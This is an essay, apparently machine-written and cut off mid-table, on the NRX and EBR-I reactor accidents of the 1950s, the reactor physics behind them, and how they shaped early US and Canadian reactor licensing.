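# Test reactor accidents of 1952–1961, their effect on reactor licensing, and AI incidents as warnings

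## How a reactor can run away, and who reviewed reactors in the 1950s

Between 1952 and 1961, accidents wrecked the cores of four government reactors. NRX, a Canadian research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, failed in 1952. The core of EBR-I, an experimental breeder reactor at a federal test site in Idaho, partly melted in 1955. Windscale Pile No. 1 in north-west England, which made plutonium for British bombs, caught fire in 1957. SL-1, a small Army power plant at the Idaho site, exploded in 1961. No commercial plant had yet suffered a disaster, so the officials who licensed the first commercial plants had to judge what a large accident might be like from a handful of small ones, and decide how much weight to give them. People who oversee artificial intelligence face a similar decision about incidents that fall short of catastrophe.

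To follow the accidents, a reader needs some reactor physics and some idea of who was checking reactors at the time.

### Reactivity and the period

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the core, and steel, water or control rods absorb others. If on average exactly one neutron from each split causes another split, power holds steady. If the average is even slightly higher, power rises until the average falls back to one.

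Engineers express the surplus as reactivity, written ρ. If k is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another, then ρ = (k − 1)/k. Power is steady when ρ is zero and rises when ρ is positive. The values are small, so a convenient unit is the milli-k (mk), one part in a thousand. Operators adjust reactivity with rods that absorb neutrons. A scram is a rapid shutdown, usually done by inserting such rods into the core all at once.

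In a reactor that uses ordinary water, a neutron lasts only about a ten-thousandth of a second before it causes the next fission or is lost. A surplus of 1 mk, or one in a thousand, compounded ten thousand times a second, would multiply the power about 22,000 times in one second, too fast for anyone to control.

Delayed neutrons make it possible to control a reactor. More than 99 percent of neutrons appear at the moment of fission, and the rest come seconds later, when some fragments of the split atoms decay. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a training text, gives the delayed share as 0.7 percent for fresh fuel and the average delay as about 12.5 seconds. As long as the chain reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going, their delay limits how fast power can rise.

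The usual measure of speed is the period, which the Department of Energy's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* (1993) defines as the time in which power changes by a factor of e, or about 2.72. When reactivity is positive but smaller than the delayed fraction, the period is roughly

T ≈ (β − ρ) / (λρ)

Here T is the period in seconds, β is the delayed neutron fraction, ρ is the reactivity, and λ is the average rate at which the sources of delayed neutrons decay, about 0.08 per second. The fuller equation in *Reactor Period*, a page from a Department of Energy training handbook, adds a term for the prompt neutrons (those that appear at once) and allows for reactivity that is still changing. Neither matters much for a small, fixed step in reactivity. If β is 0.007 and the reactivity is 1 mk, the period is 0.006 / (0.08 × 0.001), or 75 seconds, so an operator has more than a minute before the power triples.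 At 6 mk the same formula gives about 2 seconds, which is uncomfortably short but still leaves time for an automatic scram.

At 7 mk the formula gives zero. That cannot be literally right, since power does not multiply in no time at all, but it does mark the place where delayed neutrons stop governing the pace. Reactivity now equals β, and the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction by themselves. The reactor is prompt critical. Above this point a different approximation applies:

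T ≈ ℓ / (ρ − β)

The new symbol, ℓ, is the average lifetime of a prompt neutron in seconds. In a reactor with ordinary water, ℓ is roughly 0.0001 seconds, so at a reactivity of 12 mk the period is 0.0001 / 0.005, or 20 milliseconds. Doubling the reactivity from 6 to 12 mk has shortened the period about a hundredfold. If left alone, power would grow 22,000-fold in a fifth of a second, while control rods need about a second to travel into a core.

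Both formulas fail close to prompt critical. The second also depends heavily on the neutron lifetime, which varies with the type of reactor but has little effect on the period below prompt critical. The *Supplement* uses a lifetime of 0.001 seconds, ten times the figure above, which would give a period of a fifth of a second for the same 12 mk. In a fast reactor such as EBR-I, which has no material to slow its neutrons down, the lifetime is less than a millionth of a second.

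A training page from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, gives an example without delayed neutrons in which power would grow by a factor of 2 × 10^86 in one second, a number greater than that of the atoms in the observable universe. An excursion, meaning an unintended rapid rise in power, always ends long before that. The core may melt or fly apart, or the heat may lower the reactivity first.

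Engineers describe this second possibility with reactivity coefficients, which state how much reactivity changes as temperature, power or steam content rises. A negative coefficient means that reactivity falls, which counteracts the rise. In many reactors, ordinary water slows neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium most readily. Steam slows them less effectively, so boiling weakens the reaction. The Argonne National Laboratory tested this effect in Idaho with BORAX-I, a reactor that started up in 1953. After a long series of milder experiments, its engineers deliberately put the reactor through an extreme excursion. The test confirmed that steam reduces reactivity, as Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early American reactor regulation. It also melted part of the core, which showed that a negative coefficient can end an excursion without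 preventing serious damage to the reactor.

A positive coefficient reinforces the rise. It can occur where cooling water does more to absorb neutrons than to slow them, because boiling the water away then adds reactivity. NRX was this kind of reactor, using heavy water to slow its neutrons and ordinary water to cool its fuel.

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, continue to decay. This decay heat is about 6 percent of the earlier power just after shutdown and about 1 percent a few hours later. A core without cooling can therefore melt even after a successful scram. Fission products are also the main hazard to people outside the plant. Iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, collects in the thyroid gland, and caesium-137, with a half-life of thirty years, contaminates land. An accident has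 to release such materials to do harm beyond the site, but it can do so without an excursion, as the fire at Windscale did.

### Review on paper

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both built reactors and judged whether they were safe. Congress created it in 1946, and until 1954 it owned practically every reactor in the country. The AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947 to give expert advice, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. Teller's friends, anxious to get on with building, called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The nickname overstated the committee's powers. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the commissioners wanted its opinion on technical hazards but decided for themselves how to weigh those hazards against the rest of the AEC's programme.

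The committee had very little experience to draw on. Older industries had learned from accidents. Mazuzan and Walker give the example of boilers, whose accidents in the nineteenth century led many American cities and states to pass boiler laws. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned the accumulated knowledge into a code. Teller thought reactor safety could not develop this way. He wrote that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic." By his account, a mistake in an automobile might kill ten people and one in an airplane 150, but a reactor that released its fission products in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

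In the paper trial, the committee asked a reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to provide safety equipment that would rule it out. The members then tried to think of something worse. If they came up with a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. In *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, Thomas Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor regulation, writes that the worst plausible accident soon became known as the "maximum credible accident". The term came into regular use. *Hazards Summary Report for the Battelle Research Reactor*, written by Chastain, Redmond and colleagues when the Battelle Memorial Institute sought approval for a research reactor, has a heading for the maximum credible accident, followed by one for a "maximum hypothetical accident" and, some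 pages later, one for a "catastrophe plan".

The first engineer on Teller's committee objected to this method. He told Teller that safeguards should rest on actual experience rather than theory, and he resigned after a single meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. His objection had some merit, because reviewers who work this way can find only the accidents they think of, and they don't learn how likely each one is. Still, it is hard to see what else the committee could have done in 1947 except wait for reactors to fail. Accidents in the following years supplied some of the experience the engineer had wanted.

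By 1951 the AEC had formalized Teller's procedure by requiring a hazards summary report for each planned reactor, in most cases before deciding whether to build at the proposed site. The designers had to describe the reactor, its safety mechanisms and its plan of operation, list every known hazardous feature, and give the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment of each one. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure might release and what damage would follow. A section on the site covered drainage, earthquakes, weather, and the people and industries nearby. AEC staff read the report first, then passed it to the committee. The committee could approve a familiar design without a formal meeting, and it called in the designers when the problems were new.

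A separate committee, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, dealt with where to put reactors from the autumn of 1950. In July 1953 the AEC merged it with Teller's committee to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), whose part-time members reviewed reactor hazards through the 1950s and beyond. C. Rogers McCullough, a chemist from Monsanto, succeeded Teller as chairman.

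The early committee's best-known product was a rule for how much empty land a reactor needed. By 1948, on Mazuzan and Walker's account, it had settled on this formula:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of an exclusion area under the operator's control, and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. A 10-megawatt (10,000-kilowatt) reactor needed one mile. The stock of fission products grows in proportion to power, so the square root makes sense if the dose from a drifting cloud falls roughly with the square of distance. A reactor four times as powerful then needs twice the distance.

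The committee assumed an accident in which half of the fission products escaped into the open air, because the early government reactors had no containment buildings. It allowed for weather and for the time people would need to get away. Mazuzan and Walker call the result extremely conservative. That is true of the assumed release, but at the boundary the committee accepted a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which causes severe radiation sickness and kills some of those exposed. People could live in a "hazard area" beyond the boundary, but the committee wanted no large or industrially important centres of population there. It gave no formula for the area's outer edge because too much depended on local weather, terrain and water.

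The rule was workable for small reactors but came close to prohibiting large ones. In *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations*, Belles, Flanagan and colleagues (2019) apply it to a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity from 3,000 megawatts of heat and get a radius of 17 miles, which encloses about 900 square miles. Utilities wanted plants near the cities that would buy the power, because transmission lines were expensive. Designers proposed putting a strong, gastight building around the reactor. General Electric enclosed a submarine prototype at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell, and the first large civilian plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, also had containment. Reviewers came to accept such structures in place of distance, though the AEC had no standard for how much concrete or steel could replace a mile of distance and judged each case individually.

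The AEC continued to rely on distance for its own experiments. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's history, the Reactor Safeguard Committee advised building the proposed experimental reactors at a remote site rather than at an existing laboratory. The AEC chose Idaho, so both American accidents happened in near-empty country. The distance limited the possible harm to the public, though it did not protect the crew inside the building. It also limited how much could be learned from the accidents about a release near a town.

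### Licences, and the reactors that had none

The AEC used two-step licensing slightly before the law established it. North Carolina State College wanted a research reactor on its campus and needed early approval to commit the money, but it did not yet have a complete design. The AEC let the college begin construction after answering the most important safety questions, but withheld the fuel until the college had answered the rest and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The college also chose a design with a strongly negative reactivity coefficient, which its promoters thought made it student-proof. The reactor started up in September 1953, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Wellock considers it the world's first civilian reactor.

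The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Some members of Congress considered dividing these tasks between two agencies, but qualified people were scarce, and the agencies would have competed for them. The AEC gave great weight to encouraging the industry. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in early 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Mazuzan and Walker describe his feeling as widespread. The Act itself treated the early power reactors as demonstrations and called for them to be regulated as little as was consistent with public health and safety.

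A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied for a construction permit and submitted a hazards summary report. The AEC's staff and the ACRS reviewed the report separately, and the commissioners then decided whether to grant the permit. After construction, the company submitted an updated report, which the staff and the ACRS also reviewed. If the commissioners approved, the company received an operating licence and could load fuel.

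The first step was the weak point, because AEC rules allowed a conditional permit on incomplete technical information if the agency had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could be built without undue risk and that the missing information would follow. General Manager Kenneth Fields told Congress in 1956 that all the power demonstration reactors would probably need such permits, since every design was new and nobody could yet write detailed standards. But this put off the hardest safety questions until the company had spent most of its money, when a refusal would hurt it most. The AEC expected that the risk of refusal would lead companies to resolve their problems in time.

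Few people reviewed reactors. The ACRS held twenty meetings in the six years to 1953, and seven between the spring of 1954 and April 1955. That month the AEC created a full-time Hazards Evaluation Staff. When the staff moved to the licensing division later that year, it had one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries, though within a year it had fourteen professionals. From 1956 to 1957 McCullough helped direct the staff's reviews while still chairing the ACRS, which was supposed to review the same applications independently. This made some committee members uneasy.

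The Act also required reactor operators to be licensed. The AEC had opposed this as a burden and wanted to leave the supervision of operators to their employers, but members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, insisted on it. Senator John Bricker remarked that pulling the wrong lever might concern the whole community, not only the company. In April 1955 the rule would have affected only four people in the country, all at North Carolina State.

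None of this licensing applied to the reactors that failed. The two American ones, EBR-I and SL-1, belonged to the AEC, and the licensing system did not cover the AEC's own reactors or the Army's. Argonne ran EBR-I, and a contractor operated SL-1 for the Army's reactor programme. NRX and Windscale belonged to other governments and were not subject to American law.

Government reactors did not need a license, but they were still subject to review. The ACRS and its predecessor had begun by reviewing the AEC's own reactors, and the Hazards Evaluation Staff was to write safety standards for all reactors, regardless of owner, and a plan for investigating major accidents. Army reactors also had hazards reports, such as Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955). But government reactors had no separate applicant and licensing authority. The AEC took advice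 about its own reactors and then decided itself whether to run them.

An accident at one of these reactors therefore could not show that a licensing decision had been wrong. It could change licensing only if someone applied the lesson from a government test site to a private company's application. There was also little licensing to change when the accidents began. NRX failed before the United States had a law for private reactors, and EBR-I melted before the AEC had issued a construction permit for any commercial power plant.

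| Date | Accident | Review and licensing in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 1947 | | AEC sets up the Reactor Safeguard Committee |
| By 1951 | | AEC requires a hazards summary report for each planned reactor |
| December 1952 | NRX, Chalk River | |
| July 1953 | | AEC merges its two reactor committees into the ACRS |
| August 1954 | | Atomic Energy Act opens reactors to private owners under licence |
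| November 1955 | EBR-I, Idaho | |
| May 1956 | | AEC grants a construction permit for Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City |
| August 1957 | | AEC issues the first operating licence for a privately owned reactor, at Vallecitos, California |
| September 1957 | | Price-Anderson Act requires the ACRS to review every reactor application |
| October 1957 | Windscale Pile No. 1 | |
| January 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | |
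| April 1962 | | AEC adopts its first formal siting rules |

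## The NRX accident at Chalk River, 1952

The NRX reactor stood beside the Ottawa River in a forested exclusion zone, about 125 miles north-west of Ottawa. It started up in 1947 and became one of the most intense neutron sources in the world. Lewis (1951) explained in *The NRX pile at Chalk River* that heavy water allowed a small core to run on natural uranium, with 10 to 20 times the neutron flux of a graphite reactor of similar power. On the afternoon of Friday 12 December 1952, a power surge lasting about a minute wrecked the core.

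W. Bennett Lewis, who ran research at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that operated Chalk River, wrote the main account of the accident. In *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*, Lewis (1953) blames a combination of mechanical defects and operating errors that would have caused little trouble separately. He took his figures from Henderson, Johnson and Tunnicliffe (1953), who had reconstructed the surge from chart recordings and witnesses in *An Investigation of Some of the Circumstances Pertinent to the Accident*. The company was therefore investigating itself. Canada had a regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, but in *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, Boyd (2008), a former employee of the board, describes it as mainly a figurehead in its early years, with one scientist on its staff.

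### The shut-off rods

An upright aluminium tank, the calandria, held the heavy water. About 176 uranium rods passed through tubes in the tank, each with an aluminium sheath and its own jacket of flowing river water. To start the reactor, operators raised the shut-off rods, then slowly raised the heavy water level until the chain reaction sustained itself. Each three-centimetre rise in the heavy water added about 1 mk of reactivity.

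The scram used shut-off rods, which were thin steel tubes filled with boron carbide, a neutron absorber. Compressed air lifted each rod and an electromagnet held it up. In a scram, the magnet released the rod and air at 100 pounds per square inch drove it halfway into the core within half a second. Under gravity alone, a rod took three to five seconds to drop all the way in.

There were 12 of these rods, and any 7 of them in the core were enough to keep the reactor below critical. They moved in six banks of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Under the design rules, operators could raise rods only if more than seven others stayed down, or if more rods hung ready to drop than were going up. No rods hung ready at the beginning of a start-up, so the first bank, which Lewis calls the safeguard bank, had to meet the first condition. It had four rods so that raising it left eight down, one more than necessary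 in case one had failed undetected.

This count holds only if the other eight rods are really in the core. To check this, NRX had a safety circuit with limit switches at the bottom of the rods, which was supposed to block the safeguard bank from rising until all the others were down. But the switches were defective and water could flood them, so the circuit was out of service in December 1952, and the operating supervisor had accepted the extra responsibility. He had a row of lights instead. A red light meant that a rod was fully up, so when it went out, it showed only that the rod had left the top. A green light meant that a rod was fully down, but the green lights depended on the same unreliable switches.

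The rods were not very reliable either. The designers had allowed for one undetected failure, but the rods fitted so closely into their guide tubes that a little dirt could jam them. Breckon and Collins, in *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors*, count 62 rod failures in the five years before the accident, about one a month, all from jamming. Other faults occurred 18 times a month, mostly in the instruments that showed where the rods were, so a jammed rod could go undetected.

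### Buttons 4 and 1

That day, staff were taking measurements at very low power to compare the reactivity of long-used uranium rods with that of fresh ones. They had to move some of the rods between measurements, so they cooled these temporarily with hoses, at a reduced flow. One fresh rod had only air cooling. These cooling arrangements were adequate for an experiment at about 100 watts.

During the morning the physicists found that the reactor needed less heavy water than they wanted for their comparison. They decided to keep one more shut-off rod in the core, which meant changing the air valve settings in the basement. At 14:21 the operators dropped all the rods. About 15 minutes later an operator in the basement opened three or four wrong valves, and air lifted several shut-off rods out of the core.

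Red lights came on at the control desk. The supervisor telephoned the operator to stop, left his assistant at the desk and went down to the basement. Lewis writes that the supervisor was horrified at what might have happened had the operator carried on, although staff had removed some of the valve handles as a precaution. The supervisor reset the valves and checked the air pressures. The red lights went out, and he assumed that the rods had fallen back. But Henderson and colleagues concluded from the chart records that two rods had stayed up and a third had stayed at least partly up. They could not explain why.

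The supervisor telephoned his assistant, meaning to ask him to press buttons 4 and 3. Button 4 charged the air that would drive the rods down in a scram. Button 3 briefly boosted the current in the magnets, which seated the valves so that the air would not leak. He mistakenly asked for 4 and 1, and button 1 raised the safeguard bank.

The assistant had no particular reason to object, because pressing buttons 4 and 1 should have been safe with all the red lights out. But one button was on a wall panel and the other on the desk, so he had to put down the telephone to reach both, and the supervisor could not call him back. Four rods rose, leaving five or six in the core when the reactor needed seven. The air then leaked away because nobody had pressed button 3.

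Within seconds the instruments showed that the reactor was above critical. This surprised the people in the control room but did not alarm them, since the assistant could drop the four rods again. He did so about 20 seconds after raising them, but two of the red lights stayed on. Only one rod entered the core, and it took a minute and a half to reach the bottom.

The assistant telephoned the basement and urged the supervisor to do something about the air pressure. Others in the room were considering the last resort, draining the heavy water to stop the chain reaction. They knew the procedure from an experiment the day before. The assistant superintendent gave the order, and a physicist who was already reaching for the switch got to it first. Then they began to fear that draining the tank too fast would create a vacuum and crush it. The assistant superintendent stopped the draining after about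 a minute, reconsidered, and resumed it. By then the reactor's power had collapsed.

| Seconds after button 1 | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safeguard bank rises | about 100 watts |
| 20 | Assistant scrams the reactor; one rod falls slowly | about 100 kilowatts |
| 30 | Cooling water boils in some rods | 17 MW |
| 44 | Heavy-water dump starts | still rising |
| 49 | Peak | about 100 MW |
| 68 | Low power restored | |

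The times come from Lewis, who warns that most are very approximate and that some do not agree with each other.

### Checking the surge

Most of the useful instruments had gone off scale, so Henderson and colleagues had to reconstruct the power surge indirectly. They connected the reactor's power recorders to an electronic simulator and varied the reactivity until the pens moved as they had during the accident. They also asked at least seven witnesses to reproduce from memory the movement of a spot of light on a power gauge, nine to fifteen days after seeing it. Most of the witnesses put the doubling time near the end of the surge at 10 to 15 seconds, though answers ranged from 2 to 17 seconds.

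The reactivity figures agree well. With all 12 shut-off rods in the core, the reactor was about 36 mk below critical. The safeguard bank was worth about 30 mk, so raising it should have left the reactor 5 or 6 mk below critical. Instead the reactor went about 6 mk above, so roughly 11 or 12 mk of reactivity had gone unnoticed. Henderson and colleagues estimate this amount at 12 mk in one place and 10 mk in another, and Lewis uses 10 mk. By Henderson and colleagues' values for individual rods, the three suspect rods would together supply 11.5 mk.

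The investigators found that power doubled in about two seconds at 6 mk. The simple formula for the period below prompt critical gives 2.1 seconds at this reactivity, which makes the doubling time 1.4 seconds. This is close enough, because the formula is sensitive to small changes in reactivity in this range and would give a doubling time of 2.4 seconds at 5.5 mk. A rougher check also supports the investigators' figure. Power rose from about 100 watts to about 100 kilowatts in the 20 seconds before the scram, and a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or one every two seconds.

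If the delayed neutron fraction was 7 mk, the value for fresh uranium-235, NRX was 1 mk short of prompt critical. One more stuck rod, even one of the weakest, would then have added about 3 mk, enough to make the reactor prompt critical.

As the single rod that fell moved slowly into the core, the growth in power slowed. Henderson and colleagues thought that power would have levelled off at about 20 MW, below the 30 MW at which NRX normally ran. But at 17 MW the water boiled in some of the rods with temporary cooling. Losing this water added at least 2 mk of reactivity, and probably 2.5 mk or more. Because of this positive reactivity coefficient, the surge that had been levelling off began to grow again.

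The size of this jump is plausible too. Emptying one rod's cooling channel added 0.28 mk of reactivity, so nine empty channels or 18 half-empty ones would add 2.5 mk. *The Chalk River Accident in 1952* (Cross, 1980) puts the number of badly overheated rods at about 20. Most of the witnesses remembered the power doubling every 10 to 15 seconds, which requires 2.3 to 2.9 mk by the investigators' calculation and 2.6 to 3.2 mk by the simple formula.

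The peak power is less certain. Lewis puts it between 60 and 90 MW in his text, but at 100 MW in his time table. The upper limit of 90 MW is based on one recorder, whose pen would have jammed at full scale if the signal had been much stronger. Two gauges disagreed by a factor of about two, partly because shut-off rods shielded the detectors. Lewis tentatively put the energy of the whole surge at 4,000 megawatt-seconds, though Henderson and colleagues thought no reliable estimate was possible. If Lewis was right, the surge released about as much energy as NRX did in two and a quarter minutes of normal running. With normal cooling, the surge might have done no harm.

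### A million gallons

In the overheated rods, uranium melted, water jackets burst and some of the calandria's tubes ruptured. An operator in the basement saw water gushing down below the reactor. He and the supervisor suspected it was heavy water, so they rushed in with a bucket to take a sample. It was ordinary water, and it was radioactive. Upstairs, another operator reported a rumble and a spurt of water from the top of the reactor. Radiation alarms sounded, and the people in the control room put on respirators. Lewis notes that it is difficult to talk in gas masks, and after a few minutes they moved next door to plan. Sirens signalled the staff to stay indoors and later to leave the site.

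The cooling water stayed on because the exposed uranium might have heated up and caught fire without it. The water ran through the broken core into the basement, where a million gallons collected. Lewis's abstract puts the water's radioactivity at some 20,000 curies of fission products, while his text gives about 10,000 curies of long-lived fission products. He does not explain the difference. Cross repeats the lower figure, which also appears in Atomic Energy of Canada Limited's 1954 press release, *Restoration of NRX Reactor*.

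Workers built an insulated pipeline more than a mile long in about nine days of freezing weather. They pumped the contaminated water through it to trenches in a disposal ground, where it seeped into the soil. According to Cross, the radioactivity of the water that drained out of the exclusion zone never reached the permissible limit for drinking water.

Some radioactive material also went up the ventilation stack, which had no monitor. The only measurement came from the film badge of an electrician who was up a telephone pole beside the stack. The badge read 350 millirem, and from this the company's scientists estimated a release of 8,000 to 30,000 curies, mostly of short-lived material. The estimated dose at the nearest inhabited area downwind, 12 miles away, was below one millirem, and the accident injured nobody.

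Taking the reactor apart was harder than containing the water, because nobody had dismantled a large reactor before. The calandria was so radioactive that unshielded workers had to stay 50 feet away. Crews practised on a full-scale dummy, then lifted the calandria out by crane, lowered it into a canvas bag on a sled, towed it to the disposal ground and buried it in sand. The work was shared among many people to limit each person's dose. The Canadian and American armed forces sent teams, including one led by James E. Carter, a naval lieutenant who later became US president. NRX ran again after 14 months. The company described its exchange of information with the Americans as practically unrestricted, so the AEC did not have to wait for published reports to learn about the accident.

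### Lewis's lessons

Lewis did not think anyone had been unusually careless. He considered the operating errors within the normal range of human error, and the designers and managers had set out to make NRX safe despite such errors. Blaming the operator in the basement or the supervisor on the telephone would therefore have been a mistake. Cross adds that the two human errors were connected, since the first created the unusual circumstances in which the supervisor made the second.

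One remedy Lewis wanted was a better system of review and inspection that would relate current practice to the considerations behind the design. He gives no example, but the disconnected safety circuit is an obvious one. The rule of eight rods made sense in principle, but the staff kept using it after they had lost the means of checking that the eight rods were there.

Lewis's more technical lesson was that it might be safer to keep the safeguard bank raised, ready to fall, while staff prepared an experiment. At NRX all the shut-off rods had stayed in the core during preparations. If the bank had been up when the operator opened the wrong valves, Lewis argued, the reactor would have become critical immediately, the bank would have dropped, and staff would have learned that some rods were sticking. He thought this would have prevented a serious accident even if the bank had worked as badly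 as it actually did. That assessment is generous, since only one of the bank's four rods fell, and it fell slowly. The principle is still sound, because a rod already in the core cannot be dropped to shut the reactor down.

Lewis also warned against adding more safety devices, the most natural response to an accident. He wrote that NRX had a reputation for having 900 devices to shut it down and only one to start it up. A few more might make it impossible to run, or might complicate the operators' work so much that they caused a quite different accident. Boyd repeats the line about the 900 devices as a sign of how much Chalk River cared about safety, though Lewis meant it less favorably.

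### The rebuilt reactor

The best-documented consequences of the accident concern NRX itself. Manson (1965), in *Performance of the NRX Shut-Off Rods*, reports that the company's staff and an outside engineering firm reviewed the control system. Their two main recommendations were better shut-off rods and an automatic back-up, such as a heavy-water dump, in case the rods failed.

New rods took time to develop, so NRX restarted in 1954 with 18 of the old kind. Operators now raised them one at a time, and they kept four raised while the reactor was shut down for changes to its load, much as Lewis had suggested. If any rod failed to fall completely, some of the heavy water drained automatically. Over the next two years, the staff had to replace 23 rods that had failed to descend.

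In May 1956 the company installed six rods of a new design, which hung from cables and fell by gravity with a push from a spring. The old specification required rods to be halfway into the core in 0.3 seconds, and this speed required the close fit that made them jam. The new specification allowed 0.7 seconds. Manson explains that no practical system could stop every accident, so the company accepted slower rods to make them more reliable. Between their installation and June 1965, the new rods shut the reactor down 1,624 times. A rod malfunctioned on six occasions, only one of which followed a scram in normal operation.

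The dump now opened automatically in every scram, and either the dump or the rods could shut the reactor down alone. A monitoring circuit timed all six rods and six dump valves. An alarm sounded if one of them took more than two seconds, and if a second was also too slow, the reactor could not run until the superintendent used his key.

The indicators improved less. Of 64 faults in the new rods between January and October 1957, 51 came from the switches at the bottom, which were still getting wet. The company removed these switches in 1958 and instead used the rotation of the cable drum to show when a rod was down. But if a rod broke, its upper part could rise and produce normal readings while the lower part stayed in the core. The company accepted this risk, which Manson calls a real hazard.

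NRX did not fully separate control from shutdown, either. From 1958, three of its six dump valves also regulated its power in normal running. The designers of Canada's first power reactor, the Nuclear Power Demonstration, had proposed this method of control, and the company adopted it at NRX to gain experience with it.

### Numerical targets

The Canadian approach to power reactors began more ambitiously, by deciding how safe a reactor should be. Ernest Siddall looked at deaths from accidents in other large industries. Boyd dates Siddall's paper to 1954, although the article in Boyd's reference list is from 1959. Siddall assumed that society accepted these deaths, allowed for the economic benefit of a nuclear plant, and then required the plant to be ten times safer. Boyd acknowledges that the factor of ten was arbitrary. This gave a limit of one death per hundred years for a plant generating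 200 MW of electricity.

George Laurence, who directed reactor design at Chalk River and chaired the regulator's Reactor Safety Advisory Committee, turned Siddall's limit of one death per hundred years into an engineering target. A 1957 AEC study suggested that a major release of fission products might kill about 1,000 people. One such release every 100,000 years would therefore average one death per hundred years.

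Nobody can confirm by observation that a reactor fails once in 100,000 years. Laurence's way around this was to divide the plant into parts whose failures are frequent enough to measure. Boyd, in *Containment and Siting Requirements in Canada*, a paper of 1967, sets out the version that the regulator used. The first part is the process equipment, which runs the plant and includes the control system. It may have a dangerous fault at most once in three years. The second part is the protective devices, including the shutdown system, and the third is the containment. Each of these may be out of action for at most 0.3 percent of the time, and operators have to demonstrate this by regular tests. If the three parts fail independently, the frequency with which all of them fail together is at most

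1/3 × 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000003 per year

or about once in 330,000 years. (In his paper of 2008 Boyd reaches the same product from an unavailability of 0.001 for each safety system. That is a slip, since those figures give once in three million years.)

The weak point is the assumption that the parts fail independently. If a single cause can disable two of them, the product of their failure rates means very little. The regulator therefore insisted that the three parts be separate in structure and in operation, and that the shutdown system be independent of the control system. At NRX, for example, the same air system both raised the shut-off rods and drove them down. The mistake with the valves and the loss of driving force in the scram thus came from the same equipment, and the attempt to correct the mistake led to the loss.

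The evidence that the Canadians derived their doctrine from NRX comes mainly from recollections written half a century later. Boyd, who was well placed to know, comes close to saying that they did. He writes that the accident prompted many people at Chalk River to think about the safety of power reactors, and he begins his account of Siddall and Laurence there. *Learning the hard way*, an article in the Canadian Nuclear Society's *Bulletin* some fifty years after the accident, also credits it with a distinct Canadian approach to safety. The evidence from the time is more general. According to the press release of 1954, the company had applied what it learned to the design of NRU, its next large research reactor, and would apply it to a power reactor. The release does not mention risk targets or separate systems. In his 1967 paper, Boyd argues from radiation doses and failure rates, not from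 the accident.

Factors other than the accident also shaped Canadian reactor licensing. The regulator set up Laurence's committee because McMaster University wanted a research reactor and a power project was under way, and it adopted the US practice of requiring hazards reports. The best-known feature of later Canadian power reactors is a second complete shutdown system. NRX had two means of shutdown from 1956, but Boyd traces the requirement for power reactors to Bruce A, a plant begun in 1970, where reviewers doubted that a smaller containment could withstand a runaway reactor.

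## The EBR-I meltdown of 1955 and the Fermi licence dispute

The Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I) had a core about the size of an American football and produced a little over one megawatt of heat. Argonne National Laboratory ran it for the AEC in Idaho to learn whether a reactor could make as much fuel as it burned. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, a poor fuel, but a uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium, a good one. A breeder reactor therefore has a blanket of uranium-238 around its core to catch spare neutrons. EBR-I relied on fast neutrons, which water would have slowed down, so it used a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium as its coolant instead.

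EBR-I began operating in late 1951 and was the first reactor to generate electricity. In 1953 chemists found plutonium in its blanket, and the AEC announced that the reactor was making new fuel at least as fast as it used up the old. Argonne then planned a larger version, EBR-II, and the utility Detroit Edison wanted to build a full-sized breeder on Lake Erie. Both organizations looked to EBR-I for evidence of how such reactors behave.

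### The test

When EBR-I ran at high power with little coolant flowing, a rise in power added reactivity, which raised the power further. NRX had also had a positive coefficient, but boiling water caused it, and EBR-I had none. The effect in EBR-I appeared only under abnormal conditions, but coolant pumps do fail, so the designers of larger breeders needed to know its cause.

A fixed amount of reactivity makes power grow with a fixed period, so if the period shortens while nobody is moving the control rods, the core itself must be adding reactivity. Argonne had looked for this effect once before, but its recorders lagged too far behind the reactor to match power with temperature. For the repeat, the engineers connected faster recorders to a neutron detector and to thermocouples in the fuel.

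Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, wanted to heat the fuel to 500 °C to see whether it would then lose reactivity. According to *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter of the Idaho site's history *Proving the Principle*, this meant shutting off the coolant flow and disconnecting the safety devices that would have stopped the reactor before it got that hot. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, says the staff disabled the scram, or emergency shutdown, that triggered when power rose too quickly. Another automatic scram stayed in service but was set too high to prevent melting. Zinn knew the core might melt if the operators mistimed the shutdown, and he told the AEC so in advance.

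### Two seconds

The test on 29 November 1955 began at 11 watts. The operators adjusted the control rods until power was growing with a period of a little under a minute, and then left the rods alone. The period held steady for about two minutes and then began to shorten.

| Seconds from start | Power | Period | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 kW | 54 seconds | 1.1 mk |
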